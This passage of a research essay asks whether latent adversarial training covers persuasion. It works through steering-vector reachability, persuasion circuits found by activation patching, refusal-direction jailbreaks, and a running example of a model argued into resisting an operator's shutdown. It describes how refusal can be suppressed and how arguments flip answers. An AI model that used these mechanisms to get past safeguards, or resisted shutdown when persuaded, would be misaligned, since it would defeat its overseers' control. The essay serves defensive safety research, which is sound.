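Mishra and colleagues' argument is easiest to make for a random steering vector. From a given starting state, only one vector moves the model exactly to each state that a prompt can produce, and that vector is the difference between the two states. Prompts can produce only finitely many states, but there is a continuum of vectors, so a random vector has zero probability of moving the model to one of those states.

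Researchers usually build steering vectors from prompts rather than choosing them at random. They collect prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that don't, average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other. This difference-of-means vector depends on the same weights as the states that prompts produce, so adding it to one of those states could give another. If each group contained a single prompt, the vector would be f(s′) − f(s), and adding it to f(s) would give f(s′) exactly. Mishra and colleagues therefore require at least two prompts in each group. They also assume that prompt lengths vary and that the prompts in a group don't all have the same token at the same position. Under these conditions, as with random vectors, almost surely no prompt produces the steered state.

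The excluded case matters here because an argument's displacement is an example of it. Adding that displacement to the plain run gives a state that a real prompt produces.

Their last theorem concerns a vector built to make the steered state at one token match the state that another prompt produces. If the same vector is added at the next token, the steered state there almost surely differs from the one the other prompt produces. To imitate a prompt over a whole sequence, a single vector would have to produce the match at every token.

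Surprisingly, the holes owe their existence to tokens and not to the layers of the network. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that transformers can almost always reach any state if someone can choose the input vectors freely, instead of taking them from the vocabulary. In most modern models, each part of a layer normalises its input x, applies some function F and adds the result back, which gives

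$$F(\mathrm{LN}(x))+x$$

Normalisation keeps LN(x) within a fixed size, so F(LN(x)) is never longer than some number M. To produce a target y, we need an x that satisfies x = y − F(LN(x)). The right-hand side is a continuous function of x and is never longer than ‖y‖ + M, so it maps the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M around the origin into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some x in the ball satisfies the equation.

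Jiang and Haghtalab caution that this result doesn't carry over directly to prompts. It does undercut the reason Casper and colleagues gave in their early footnote, that the maps between layers cannot produce some outputs. The footnote's conclusion still holds because real inputs are made of tokens.

### What follows for latent attacks

None of the three theorems is about LAT. Its search computes a new δ for each training prompt, so δ is neither random nor an average over a fixed set of prompts. The theorem about forced matches comes closest, but it assumes that the same vector is added at every token, whereas δ can have a different vector at each token. With a large enough budget, a latent attack could add one vector at "tonight" and another at the full stop to match the argument's states throughout the request. The states would stop matching in the reply, because the model would have no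 page of argument to attend to.

An attack found by gradient search will still almost certainly miss every reachable state, because nothing directs the search toward them. But nearly every other point in the ball is also unreachable. Moving an ordinary prompt's state by a billionth in a random direction makes it unreachable, though the model would give the same answer.

Even rounding can produce a state that a prompt can't reach exactly. In their own tests, Mishra and colleagues processed inputs in batches, which slightly changes the arithmetic, so the same prompt no longer produced exactly the same activations. They accepted a token as a match when its distance was about ten times smaller than the next best token's. If an exact match were required, a prompt run in a batch would produce a state that the same prompt run alone could not reach, so exact unreachability can't distinguish useful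 attacks from useless ones.

The theorems also address the converse of the coverage claim. They concern whether some prompt can produce a given change to the activations, while coverage requires that some latent attack reproduce the effect of a given argument. Some change to the activations always reproduces that effect, and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses this fact to write the effect of a steering prompt as an intervention on activations, with a separate term for each token and layer. The open question for coverage is whether that change fits within the attack's budget. The theorems are more relevant to the complaint about waste, but the conclusion they support there is too broad, because it counts nearly every attack as wasteful, including useful ones.

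A better test would ask whether a reachable state lies close enough to the attacked one for training to carry over. Suppose z is an attacked state, p is a prompt, and the loss changes by at most Λ for each unit of distance between z and f(p). Then

$$L(g(f(p)))\;\le\;L(g(z))+\Lambda\,\|f(p)-z\|$$

If Λ is 0.2 and the distance is 0.5, the loss on the prompt is at most 0.1 higher than on the attacked state, so training against the attack also protects the model on that prompt. If Λ is 20, the loss could be up to 10 higher, and the bound guarantees almost nothing. Latent attacks search for directions in which the loss rises quickly, so Λ may be large around the states they reach, at least before training has flattened the loss there. We therefore have to judge closeness by how the later layers respond to the difference between two states, as well as by the size of that difference. Mishra and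 colleagues leave the question of how close steered states are to natural ones for future work.

### Looking for a matching prompt

Nobody can check every prompt, so Mishra and colleagues tested only some ways of finding one that produces a steered state. They used three small chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B) and two kinds of steering, with ten prompts for each kind. One kind removes a direction associated with refusal, which makes the model answer harmful requests. The other adds an "evil" persona.

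The search for a matching prompt used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary in the first position until one produces the observed state, then fixes that token and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations in all three models, but failed at the first token every time when given steered activations.

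Mishra and colleagues then took the nearest token at each position, even though none matched. This mostly reconstructed the original prompt, and the model answered the reconstruction as it would without steering. Stronger steering didn't lead to a different prompt either. They conclude that steering causes unnatural shifts that another prompt can't imitate.

Geometry offers a less dramatic explanation. Let x be the state of the original first token, x′ the state of a rival token and v the steering change. The rival is nearer to x + v only if

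$$v\cdot(x'-x)\;>\;\tfrac12\|x'-x\|^2$$

If the rival is 10 units away, v needs a component of more than 5 in its direction. In the 2,048 dimensions of Llama-3.2-1B, a random vector of length 20 typically has a component of about 0.4 along any given direction. A steering vector isn't random, but it represents refusal or malice, so there is no particular reason to expect it to point from one first word to another. The original token should therefore stay nearest even under strong steering.

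SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so its candidates don't include prompts that add a page of argument before the request. The result shows that replacing words one by one doesn't reproduce steering, as few people would have expected it to.

Mishra and colleagues tried several other searches. An automatic prompt optimiser produced a prompt that told the model to comply with the request and begin with the wording of the steered reply, but the model refused. They also optimised a prefix of up to 15 "soft tokens", vectors that need not correspond to any word, and this failed to reproduce the steered replies too. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem implies that suitable input vectors exist if all of them can be chosen freely. The soft-token result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the request's own vectors stayed fixed, but such a failure is weak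 evidence that no suitable input exists.

In another test, the Llama model copied a steered reply word for word when told to, but its activations on those words still didn't match the steered ones. A prompt can therefore produce the same text as steering from a different internal state. One caption in the paper claims that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, which is true only if "behaviour" means the internal states. Mishra and colleagues also warn that success in steering a model is not evidence that a user could get the same result with a prompt. This claim is narrower and better supported, and it fits their example of a LAT-trained model that withstood a simple text attack but not steering.

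### The same behaviour by different routes

The most informative experiment used progressively longer prompts. Models can stop refusing harmful requests after reading many examples of such requests with compliant answers. Mishra and colleagues put these examples before a harmful request, doubling the number from 1 up to 64. They then measured how far the activations on the request and a fixed reply were from the steered activations on the same words.

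In the Llama model, the steered state was closest to the state with no examples and farther from the states with 32 and 64 examples, when the model often complied. If the examples worked in the same way as steering, one might expect this distance to shrink as the model stopped refusing. It also failed to shrink in Qwen, Gemma and a quantized version of Llama, though the increase there was "rather flat". Mishra and colleagues infer that examples and steering have a similar effect by different means.

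The inference is plausible, but the distance on its own can't establish it. Call the steering change v and the displacement caused by the examples d. The squared distance between the two resulting states is

$$\|v-d\|^2=\|v\|^2+\|d\|^2-2\,v\cdot d$$

Suppose v has length 5, and the examples move the model's state by the full 5 in the same direction but also by 12 in other directions, which encode their topics and format. The examples then increase the distance to the steered state from 5 to 12, even though they reproduce the whole steering change. Sixty-four examples make a long prefix, and any long prefix is likely to add this kind of displacement. Comparing them with equally long harmless examples would help, as would measuring how much of d lies along v.

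Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, offer better evidence for different routes, although their steering experiments concern translation and verb tense, not safety. For translation, they gave a Llama model ten word pairs such as "dog → perro", followed by a new word. In a second version of the prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "dog" might go with "gato". They then tried to restore the correct behaviour by changing activations at the last token. They did the same with a Qwen model that had to put verbs into the past tense. They used 64 new prompts per model.

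Replacing the last token's state with the one from the correct prompt, at a chosen layer and all later ones, produced the right answer on every prompt. Replacing it at the chosen layer alone achieved almost none of the gain from the full replacement, as these shares show.

| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
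| Steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

The usual steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering worked without recreating the state that the correct prompt produces.

The failed replacement matters more for LAT than the size of the steering vectors. The state from the correct prompt is reachable, and getting there took only a small change, with a median length of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. A latent attack could therefore match a real prompt's state at one token and layer and still have almost none of the prompt's effect, presumably because later layers still use the rest of the text. But LAT perturbs every token of the request, and some versions attack several layers, so it has more ways to reproduce an argument's effect than this one-token test allowed.

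Small changes to activations can sometimes replace real input. Shih and colleagues also trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. When they edited the activations at a written state, without changing the visible text, the Qwen model usually applied the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases for one system of moves and 91% for another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. The training had taught the model to store the state at a known token and read it from there. If a model similarly records a conclusion such as "this shutdown would cause harm" at one token, a latent attack there could replace the argument that led to it. If the model goes back to the argument each time, the attack would have to change much more than the activations at that token.

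### Steering and context as changes to one belief

A rival account treats steering and context as two ways of changing the same thing. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, suppose that a model holds a degree of belief in some concept, such as "I am speaking as a psychopath". Examples in the prompt provide evidence for it, and steering changes how likely it was before the evidence arrived. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior. The logarithm of the odds is then a simple sum:

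$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples and b is the model's initial leaning. The constants a and γ describe how strongly the model responds to steering and to examples, and α makes each further example count for less.

Suppose a and γ are 1, α is 0.5 and b is −6. Without steering, the odds become even when √N equals 6, which takes 36 examples. With a steering strength of 2, √N only has to equal 4, which takes 16 examples. With a strength of 6, the odds are even without any examples. Probability is an S-shaped function of the log odds, so a few more examples near even odds can change the answer abruptly.

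Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 128 examples. The model answered yes-or-no questions about whether it would make certain statements, and the examples were earlier questions answered in the voice of a persona. One persona was psychopathic, one Machiavellian and one narcissistic, and two expressed forms of nihilism. The predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the observed ones at steering strengths that weren't used to fit the formula. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the model to switch answers, with a correlation of 0.97.

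If persuasive arguments fit this pattern, effect coverage is more likely, because moderate steering can have the same effect as many examples. But the experiments concern role-play, and an example of a persona's answer isn't a reason to adopt the persona. The account covers only concepts with two sides, and the formula fits average behaviour better than individual answers. Steering worked at only one or a few layers and had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini. When steering was too strong, the relationship broke down. Bigelow and colleagues attribute this to states outside the region where the model represents the belief, and a latent attack can search for those states.

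Mishra and colleagues reply that the account is a useful abstraction but doesn't describe what happens inside the model. Steering can produce states that no prompt produces, so there may be no set of examples that recreates the same internal path. They compare the account with earlier attempts to equate learning from examples in a prompt with gradient descent. Those attempts worked in idealised theory but were hard to confirm in real models.

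The reply is correct about internal paths, but it does not refute the formula. Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts the probability of an answer, and two quite different states can give the same probability. Adding 3 to the log-odds by steering may involve different components of the network than adding 3 through examples, but the result is the same.

For LAT, the disagreement is about which term in the sum the training changes. Suppose training against latent attacks strengthens the model's initial leaning, moving b from −6 to −8. The model then needs 64 examples to change sides instead of 36, so it is also more resistant to text. Now suppose training only makes the model less sensitive to the attacked direction, cutting a from 1 to 0.25. Steering with a strength of 6 then adds 1.5 to the log-odds instead of 6, and the model looks much more robust. But without steering, it still changes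 sides after 36 examples. Researchers could find out which happens by fitting the formula before and after LAT, and they could replace the examples with arguments against oversight.

### Judging whether a state is close to natural

A direct way to study approximate reachability is to search for text that produces a state close to a steered one. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes ActGCG, which searches for a prompt suffix that reproduces the steered activations at four layers, such as those produced by a vector that steers the model toward German. ActGCG can add tokens, so it isn't restricted to a fixed length as SipIt is, and matching several layers gives some protection against the problem that Shih and colleagues found. Finding a suffix that comes close would prove that the steered state has a reachable neighbour, but the suffix might be an unreadable string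 that no one would use to persuade anyone. A failed search would prove little.

Another approach is to learn what natural activations look like. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model, the kind of system that generates images from noise, on one billion activation vectors from ordinary web text. To correct a steered activation, the method mixes it half and half with random noise, and the diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps. The result looks more like a natural activation but tends to keep the meaning that steering added.

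The tests covered steering toward positive sentiment, particular features and personas, including an evil one. For the same strength of steering effect, the corrected activations gave more fluent text. At least some of the unnatural part of a steered state is therefore unnecessary for its effect. This is modest evidence against the idea that steering works only because it pushes activations outside their natural range.

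A developer could apply the same correction to latent attacks during LAT, as one way to carry out the University of Oxford proposal. But the diffusion model evaluates each token's activation separately, so every activation in an attacked prompt could look natural even if no text produces them together. The model was also trained on web documents, so it might treat the state after forty messages of debate about shutdown as unnatural because such debates are rare in those documents. The correction would then push the search away from the states that LAT most needs to cover.

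Even with a good measure of naturalness, we would still not know which departures matter. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures, such as those along a direction that later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways that natural inputs do not. Suppose a unit responds only when two features add up to more than 10. In ordinary text either feature can reach 8, but they never rise together. An attack that sets both to 6 activates the unit, and training against that attack fixes a weakness that no argument could exploit.

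*Addressing divergent representations* leaves open how to tell the two kinds apart in general. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason. Persuasion offers a partial way around this obstacle. When an argument changes a model's answer, the run with the argument is natural by construction, so researchers can record which later-layer components respond to it. If a latent attack changes the same answer mainly through components that do not respond in that run or in runs with many other successful arguments, it is probably using a hidden pathway.

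## How far and in which directions persuasive text moves a model

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, made this kind of recording for arguments that persuade a model to abandon a correct factual answer. They traced the effect from words in the argument to the letter the model gives as its answer. They did not test arguments for giving up a commitment, so applying their results to the shutdown case requires a further inference.

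### Talking a model out of a correct answer

The main test set has 489 factual questions, each with four options, one of them correct. Nine short appeals promote one of the wrong options. Three use logic, three claim credibility and three appeal to emotion. The user asks the question in one message, then argues for the wrong answer in the next before listing the options. In the clean version, the user instead says they have no preferred answer. In both versions, a system message tells the model to put accuracy before agreement.

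The test covered four open models. On questions that a model had answered correctly in the clean version, an appeal led to a wrong answer 34% of the time in Gemma-3-12B, 47% in Llama-3-8B, 54% in Qwen3-4B and 63% in OLMo-2-7B.

The question comes before the appeal, so the activations at its tokens are the same in both versions. Of the tokens that the two versions share, only those in the options and the closing instruction can have different activations.

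Sun and colleagues used activation patching to find the components responsible. They ran a model on the persuasive prompt but replaced one component's output with its output from the clean run. If the correct answer became more likely, that component had carried some of the appeal's effect. They tested every attention head this way, including all 1,024 in Llama-3-8B. Attention heads are the units within a layer that move information between tokens. They used only cases in which the appeal had moved the model to the promoted answer and the model had favoured its choice by at least 10 percentage points both with and without the appeal. For Llama, 277 of 1,179 cases qualified.

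Most heads made almost no difference. In Llama, one head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.28 points on average, while the next best head raised it by 12.00. Gemma and OLMo also had one dominant head each. Qwen had two, which restored 28 and 36 points separately but 80 together.

### From a name in the appeal to a letter in the answer

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, then copies information from the tokens in proportion to these weights. An appeal could therefore change either the weights or the information copied. Sun and colleagues separated these possibilities by restoring only the clean attention weights over the list of options in Llama's layer-17 head. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 42.10 points, or 89% of the increase from restoring the head's whole output. The share was lower in the other models, at about 74%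 in OLMo for example, but the attention weights accounted for most of the increase in all of them.

The head copies the identity of whichever option it attends to. Its outputs cluster around the four corners of a tetrahedron, one for each option. When an appeal succeeds, the output jumps from the corner for the correct answer to the corner for the option the appeal promotes.

What decides where the head attends is mostly a single number at each option. Write r_T for the residual vector at the last token and r_j for the vector at token j. The attention score of token j is then approximately

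$$(u_q\cdot r_T)\;c\;(u_k\cdot r_j)$$

where u_q and u_k are fixed directions and c is a positive constant. The first two factors are the same for every option, so the option with the largest component along u_k gets the most attention. Sun and colleagues call this component the option-routing feature. On factual questions, the approximation agreed with the full calculation on 75% to 80% of the three most attended tokens.

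The appeal affects this feature through heads in earlier layers. To show this, Sun and colleagues replaced the promoted answer's name in the appeal with a generic phrase. For example, they replaced "Christopher Columbus" with "a person" in an appeal describing him as a skilled navigator. They kept the altered appeals that left the model's answer correct. They then copied the outputs of eight earlier heads at the option tokens from the run with the name into the run without it.

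In Llama, this operation closed 72% of the gap between the two runs in the probability of the correct answer. In Gemma it closed only 12%, although the reverse operation closed 63%. These heads are evidently necessary for misleading Gemma, but they are rarely sufficient on their own. The account of how an appeal changes the answer is therefore more complete for some models than for others.

### One direction, but how far along it?

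This mechanism makes effect coverage easier. An appeal may change the option tokens in many ways, but a latent attack only has to raise the routing feature at the wrong option or lower it at the correct one.

Whether that change fits within the budget depends on distance as well as direction. Sun and colleagues report changes in probability and shares of variance, but not how far the activations move or how that distance compares with the budget of a latent attack. The shares of variance do not measure distance. Three components explain 84.54% of the variance in the output of Llama's layer-17 head, so the outputs lie close to a three-dimensional space, but they could be 1 unit or 100 units apart within it.

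The sharp jump between corners doesn't settle the matter either, because it occurs in the head's output at the last token and the cause lies in the option tokens. Attention can turn a small change in one into a large change in the other. If only two options compete, the wrong one's share of attention is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(k_{\text{wrong}}-k_{\text{right}})}}$$

where k is the routing feature and β combines the two factors that all options share. With β = 5, moving the difference from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the share from 8% to 92%. The output then jumps almost the whole way from one corner to another, even though the features changed by only 1 relative to each other. The patching experiments also left out near-ties, which makes the jump look cleaner than it would across all appeals.

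We can estimate what it would cost a latent attack to close the gap between two options. Llama rescales each residual vector before a head uses it, to a length of about 64 if we ignore the learned weights. Let G be the gap in the routing feature after rescaling, and n the length of the original vectors. The cheapest change along u_k moves each option halfway, and its L2 norm over both tokens is roughly

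$$\frac{G}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{n}{64}$$

With an invented gap of 8, this comes to 1.4 for vectors of length 16, 5.7 for length 64 and 11.3 for length 128. A budget of 6 would cover the first two but not the third. The search might also find a smaller change that alters the answer without involving the routing feature, in which case the attack succeeds without reproducing the internal change the appeal caused.

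Sun and colleagues also changed the routing feature directly. They removed it from every token that the chosen head could see, then set it to eight standard deviations on one option. Llama picked that option 56% of the time, Gemma 76%, OLMo 88% and Qwen 90%. Changes in random directions left the rate at about 25%, which is what chance would give with four options. The feature clearly influences the answer, but in Llama it often failed to determine it, even at this strength. The eight standard deviations don't measure how far an appeal moves an option, because Sun and colleagues counted from zero and an option's unaltered value may not be zero.

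The effect also depends on which token receives the change. Adding the same vector to all four options would not change their order, so uniform activation steering would not reproduce this mechanism. Latent attacks can differ from token to token, so they are better suited to imitating such an appeal.

### Names, reasons and evidence

Much of the effect of an appeal that praises Columbus as a navigator may come from mentioning him, since the appeal hardly argues that he is the answer to the question. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing names with descriptions, such as "Herodotus" with "the Father of History". The share of appeals that led to a wrong answer fell from 47% to 34% in Llama and from 54% to 27% in Qwen. The same heads remained the most influential, so the mechanism doesn't depend on a literal match between names. But naming the answer accounts for about half of the appeals'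 success in Qwen.

Attention in the earlier heads shows a similar pattern. In the heads that Sun and colleagues selected, about 40% of the attention from the promoted option's text went to the appeal. Of the attention to the appeal, 29% went to pieces of the name, which made up 5.5% of the appeal's tokens, and 53% went to other words. These heads respond strongly to names, but other parts of the appeal may matter too. Sun and colleagues caution that these attention weights don't show which words caused the change.

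A moral argument against shutdown gives the model no list of answers to attend to, such as "agree" or "decline", so the model has to compose its reply. Something like the routing feature might still exist at words in the operator's message such as "shutting" or "tonight", but that would be a different circuit from the one in these experiments. Sun and colleagues leave open whether their circuit operates when a model writes freely.

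Persuasion about facts can also be narrow. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had four models try to convince one another of false claims. Persuasion succeeded less often when they reworded the question to the listener. Answers about neighbouring facts hardly changed, except for slight instability when a Falcon model was the listener. An appeal that made a model generally more gullible should have affected those answers too. The pattern fits an effect specific to a particular answer, like that of the routing feature. But these results concern the models' answers, so they can't confirm the mechanism.

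They also instructed the persuaders to use each of eleven strategies, including flattery, repetition and appeals to authority. No strategy worked best across all subjects and models. Different strategies might still produce the same internal change, but it would be risky to measure the displacement from one strategy and assume that the others produce displacements of the same length.

The same heads also respond to good reasons. Sun and colleagues paired short passages that left a question unanswerable with longer ones that supplied the missing evidence. They copied the output of a single head from the run with the evidence into the run without it. Copying Llama's layer-17 head, again the most influential of the model's 1,024, produced the supported answer in 45% of cases. The figure was 47% for Gemma's main head, and 6% and 1% for Qwen's two.

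A developer therefore could not safely teach a model to ignore the routing direction, since valid information may also move the model along it. For example, an operator might warn the model that the next system has no access to the patients' records, and the model should take this into account in its notes. If training made the model insensitive to every change along this direction, the model could stop responding to such warnings as well as to bad arguments. Targeted attacks reduce the danger only if the good answers used in training still take valid objections into account.

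### A small correction

Sun and colleagues used the circuit to build a defence. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token to decide how much attention that token gets. They left the model's weights frozen and added a correction to the keys of the dominant heads, replacing W_K h with

$$W_K h + B(A^\top h)$$

Here h is the vector the head receives at a token, and W_K turns it into a key. The matrix A extracts two features from h, and B turns them into an adjustment. Training on persuasive prompts favoured the correct answer over the promoted one, and a separate loss kept the model's answers to clean prompts close to the originals. The results on new factual questions were as follows.

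| Model | Correct under persuasion, before | After | Clean decisions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.70% | 75.13% | 95.24% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.61% | 79.91% | 95.74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.81% | 90.08% | 96.43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.38% | 75.13% | 95.24% |

The correction raised accuracy by 12.30 to 41.27 points. The confidence intervals are wide, but the same correction in randomly chosen heads did almost nothing, and reversing its sign lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points. The correction also helped against kinds of appeal it wasn't trained on. When trained only on appeals to credibility and emotion, it raised Llama's accuracy against logical appeals from 41% to 66%.

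It is less clear what the model learned. In the training data, the user always argues for a wrong answer, so a correction that steered the model away from whatever the user favoured would do well even if it did not distinguish bad arguments from good ones. The clean prompts don't test for this because they contain no argument. Sun and colleagues could have checked by adding appeals for the correct answer.

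The correction had larger side effects in a second task, where the model had to choose the best of four web pages, one of which contained a hidden instruction to select it. The correction reduced how often the model chose that page by 29 to 47 points, but it also changed between 18% and 32% of decisions when no page contained an instruction. The training penalised the page with the instruction even when the model would have chosen it on its merits. The instructions are orders with hardly any reasons given, so this result is less relevant to persuasion than the results on factual questions.

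The result shows that a very small change to the weights can make a model considerably harder to persuade about facts. Latent adversarial training could in principle find a similar change, but the correction came from training on persuasive text, and training against latent attacks may not change the same weights. For example, an attack at layer 24 could write the wrong answer directly into the last token, seven layers after Llama's dominant head has acted. Training would then strengthen the later layers and could leave the routing unchanged.

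### Tokens that an attack cannot add

Later layers can attend to an argument's own tokens, a channel that the attacks of Sheshadri and colleagues lack. To see when this matters, consider one head at the last token. Let o be its output when it attends only to the original request, and suppose the argument takes a share λ of its attention. If the request's own vectors stay the same, the output becomes

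$$o'=(1-\lambda)\,o+\lambda\,\bar v$$

where v̄ is the average of what the head copies from the argument. The change is λ(v̄ − o). An attack could produce the same change by shifting what the head copies from every request token by that amount. No single head can therefore distinguish an argument from a suitable attack.

Imitating an argument with one attack is difficult because the attack has to work for many attention heads at once. After an attack at layer 8 of a model like Llama-3-8B, roughly 24 layers remain, with 32 heads each, and each of these 768 heads may use different information from the argument. The attack only has to reproduce the information used by heads that affect the answer, but it has to do so within its perturbation budget. If the model needs many details from the argument, one perturbation may not be enough.

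The extra tokens matter much less if the model has already drawn its conclusion from the argument and stored it in the request's tokens, as largely happens in Sun and colleagues' circuit. Using the appeals with descriptions instead of names, they restored only how Llama's layer-17 head divided its attention among the four options, and left its attention to the appeal unchanged. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 51 points, compared with 55 for restoring the head's whole output. The appeal's effect is therefore mostly in the option tokens by layer 17, so an attack that edits those tokens in an earlier layer might be enough.

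Even so, the appeal remained in the prompt in all of these tests, and restoring the whole output closed only two-thirds of the gap between the clean and persuaded runs. Other heads may have been attending to the appeal directly. A cleaner test would start from the prompt without an appeal and replace the vectors at the option tokens with those from the persuaded run, one layer at a time. If replacing them at layer 16 changes the answer but replacing them at layer 4 does not, the appeal's tokens matter between those layers and little afterwards.

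The longer prompt also shifts the options to later positions, but this is probably harmless. When Sun and colleagues removed the position information from the dominant heads, the option that received the most attention stayed the same in at least 98.57% of the factual prompts.

The model in these experiments answers with one letter, but the model in the shutdown case has to write a reply. It might begin by declining, then return to the argument for the point about patients and again for the point about obedience. A perturbation at the operator's two sentences would have to supply all this material in advance. The perturbation might make the model decline in the first sentence without reproducing the rest of the reply. That could be enough for training if the first sentence settles whether the model resists, but not if the model agrees at first and starts to resist while restating the argument.

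### Changing the judgment or only the response

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it, at different token positions. Steering along a refusal direction may therefore leave the model's judgment of harmfulness unchanged. *HARC* (2026) finds that in Llama-3.1-8B the harmfulness and refusal directions are tightly coupled in the middle layers and most separate in the late ones. It hypothesises that some jailbreaks exploit this separation by suppressing refusal, whether or not the model still represents the request as harmful.

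A persuasive argument could instead convince the model that the request is harmless, leaving it no reason to refuse. A latent attack that searches for the easiest way to produce a harmful answer might suppress refusal without changing this judgment. Training against that attack would then teach the model to refuse requests it recognises as harmful, which doesn't help if an argument has convinced it that the request is harmless. Similarly, an attack in the shutdown case could suppress agreement while the model still regards the shutdown as legitimate, whereas a moral argument could change that view.

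*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* claims that adversarial attacks on language models share one mechanism, removing a single refusal feature from the residual stream. It also claims that removing this feature approximates the worst-case perturbation, and it trains models against the removal. If persuasive arguments also remove this feature, a single type of latent attack could cover the effects of very different texts.

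This approach also avoids part of the budget problem. For a residual vector r and a feature direction u of length 1, removing the feature means subtracting (r·u)u, a change of length |r·u|. If the feature has a value of 12, removing it requires a change of length 12, so an attack with a budget of 6 could remove at most half of it. An attack that always removes the whole feature instead makes a change as large as the feature's value in that model. A developer who knew the direction in which arguments against oversight move a model could remove it the same way. The direction for refusing harmful requests may not be the right one, because refusing a harmful request is different from accepting a shutdown.

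A displacement in a model's activations may reflect the model's decision instead of what led to it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* warns that jailbreaks may resemble harmless prompts at the tokens after the instruction because the model accepts both. Sun and colleagues' jump between corners has the same limitation. If we measure only at the last token, every successful argument will seem to move the model in the direction of success. We need to compare successful arguments with failed ones and also measure at earlier tokens and layers.

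In Sun and colleagues' persuaded runs, simple classifiers could tell the correct option's tokens from the promoted option's with 81% to 90% accuracy, even when the model chose the wrong answer. This does not establish that the model still represented which answer was right, because the appeal usually names the promoted option and the classifiers could be detecting which option the user had argued for.

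### Comparing displacement with the budget

The missing measurement needs two numbers at each attacked layer ℓ. One is the length of the displacement relative to the budget, and the other is the share of its squared length that lies in directions latent attacks use:

$$\rho_\ell=\frac{\|d_\ell\|}{\varepsilon_\ell},\qquad s_\ell=\frac{\|P_\ell d_\ell\|^2}{\|d_\ell\|^2}$$

Researchers could obtain P by collecting many latent attacks at the layer, finding the main directions in which they vary, and projecting the displacement onto those directions. They could then use the product ρ√s to compare the budget with only the part of the displacement in those directions.

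Sheshadri and colleagues attack layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 in their jailbreak experiments and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 when they remove backdoors. Each layer has its own L2 budget. They chose the budgets by trying several values but don't report them, so the budget of 6 in the following table is invented. The displacements are also invented, and represent the effect of placing a page of argument before the shutdown notice. All lengths are computed over the notice's tokens together.

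| Layer | Budget ε | Displacement ‖d‖ | Ratio ρ | Share s in attack directions | Length of that part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 | 4% | 1.8 |
| 16 | 6 | 24 | 4 | 6.25% | 6 |
| 24 | 6 | 48 | 8 | 25% | 24 |
| 30 | 6 | 90 | 15 | 36% | 54 |

With these numbers, no layer has state coverage, because every ratio exceeds 1. Effect coverage is still possible at layers 8 and 16, where the part of the displacement in the attack directions fits within the budget. But if the model still resists after researchers remove this part from the persuaded run, the argument works through directions that the attacks don't use. The larger shares at layers 24 and 30 don't justify confidence in coverage, because by then the displacement may mostly represent the decision itself.

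Whether a share of 4% is large depends on how many directions P includes. If P covers 40 of 4,096 dimensions, a random displacement would have a share of about 1%, so 4% would suggest that the argument and the attacks have something in common. If P covers 400, a random displacement would have a share of about 10%, and 4% would be less than chance.

The ratio can also make the attacks look weaker than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues optimise the attacks at all four layers together, and a change at layer 8 grows or shrinks before it reaches layer 16. If a change of 6 grows to 20 and the attack at layer 16 adds 6 in the same direction, the total there is 26. That exceeds the displacement of 24 in the table, even though the ratio at that layer is 4. Researchers should therefore measure how far the joint attack moves each layer as well as its budget there.

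Shih and colleagues measured small natural changes, but their shuffled prompts had the same words and length as the correct ones. A page of moral argument adds new topics and a new tone, so measuring its effect requires a control text of similar length that gives no reason to resist. Sun and colleagues' neutral sentence is too short for this, but their appeals with the name replaced are nearly ideal because almost everything else stays the same.

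It would also help to express both lengths relative to how much activations normally vary in each direction. In one experiment on removing knowledge of the Harry Potter books, Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the activations this way before limiting the size of the attacks. The model kept more of its general ability but also more of the unwanted knowledge. They also changed how they updated the weights, so the rescaling may not have caused either effect.

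Researchers also have to repeat the measurement after training, because directions found before training may miss part of what matters afterwards. *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal* found that refusal seemed to be spread over more components in a model trained with latent attacks. Refusal directions taken from that model also produced more effective attacks on all three models compared, although the model trained with latent attacks still refused most often.

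Sun et al. and Sheshadri et al. both used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, and Sheshadri et al. have released their trained models. Someone could run the factual appeals and the shutdown notice through the original and trained models and fill in a table like the one above with measured values.

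## Whether directions keep their meaning over a long conversation

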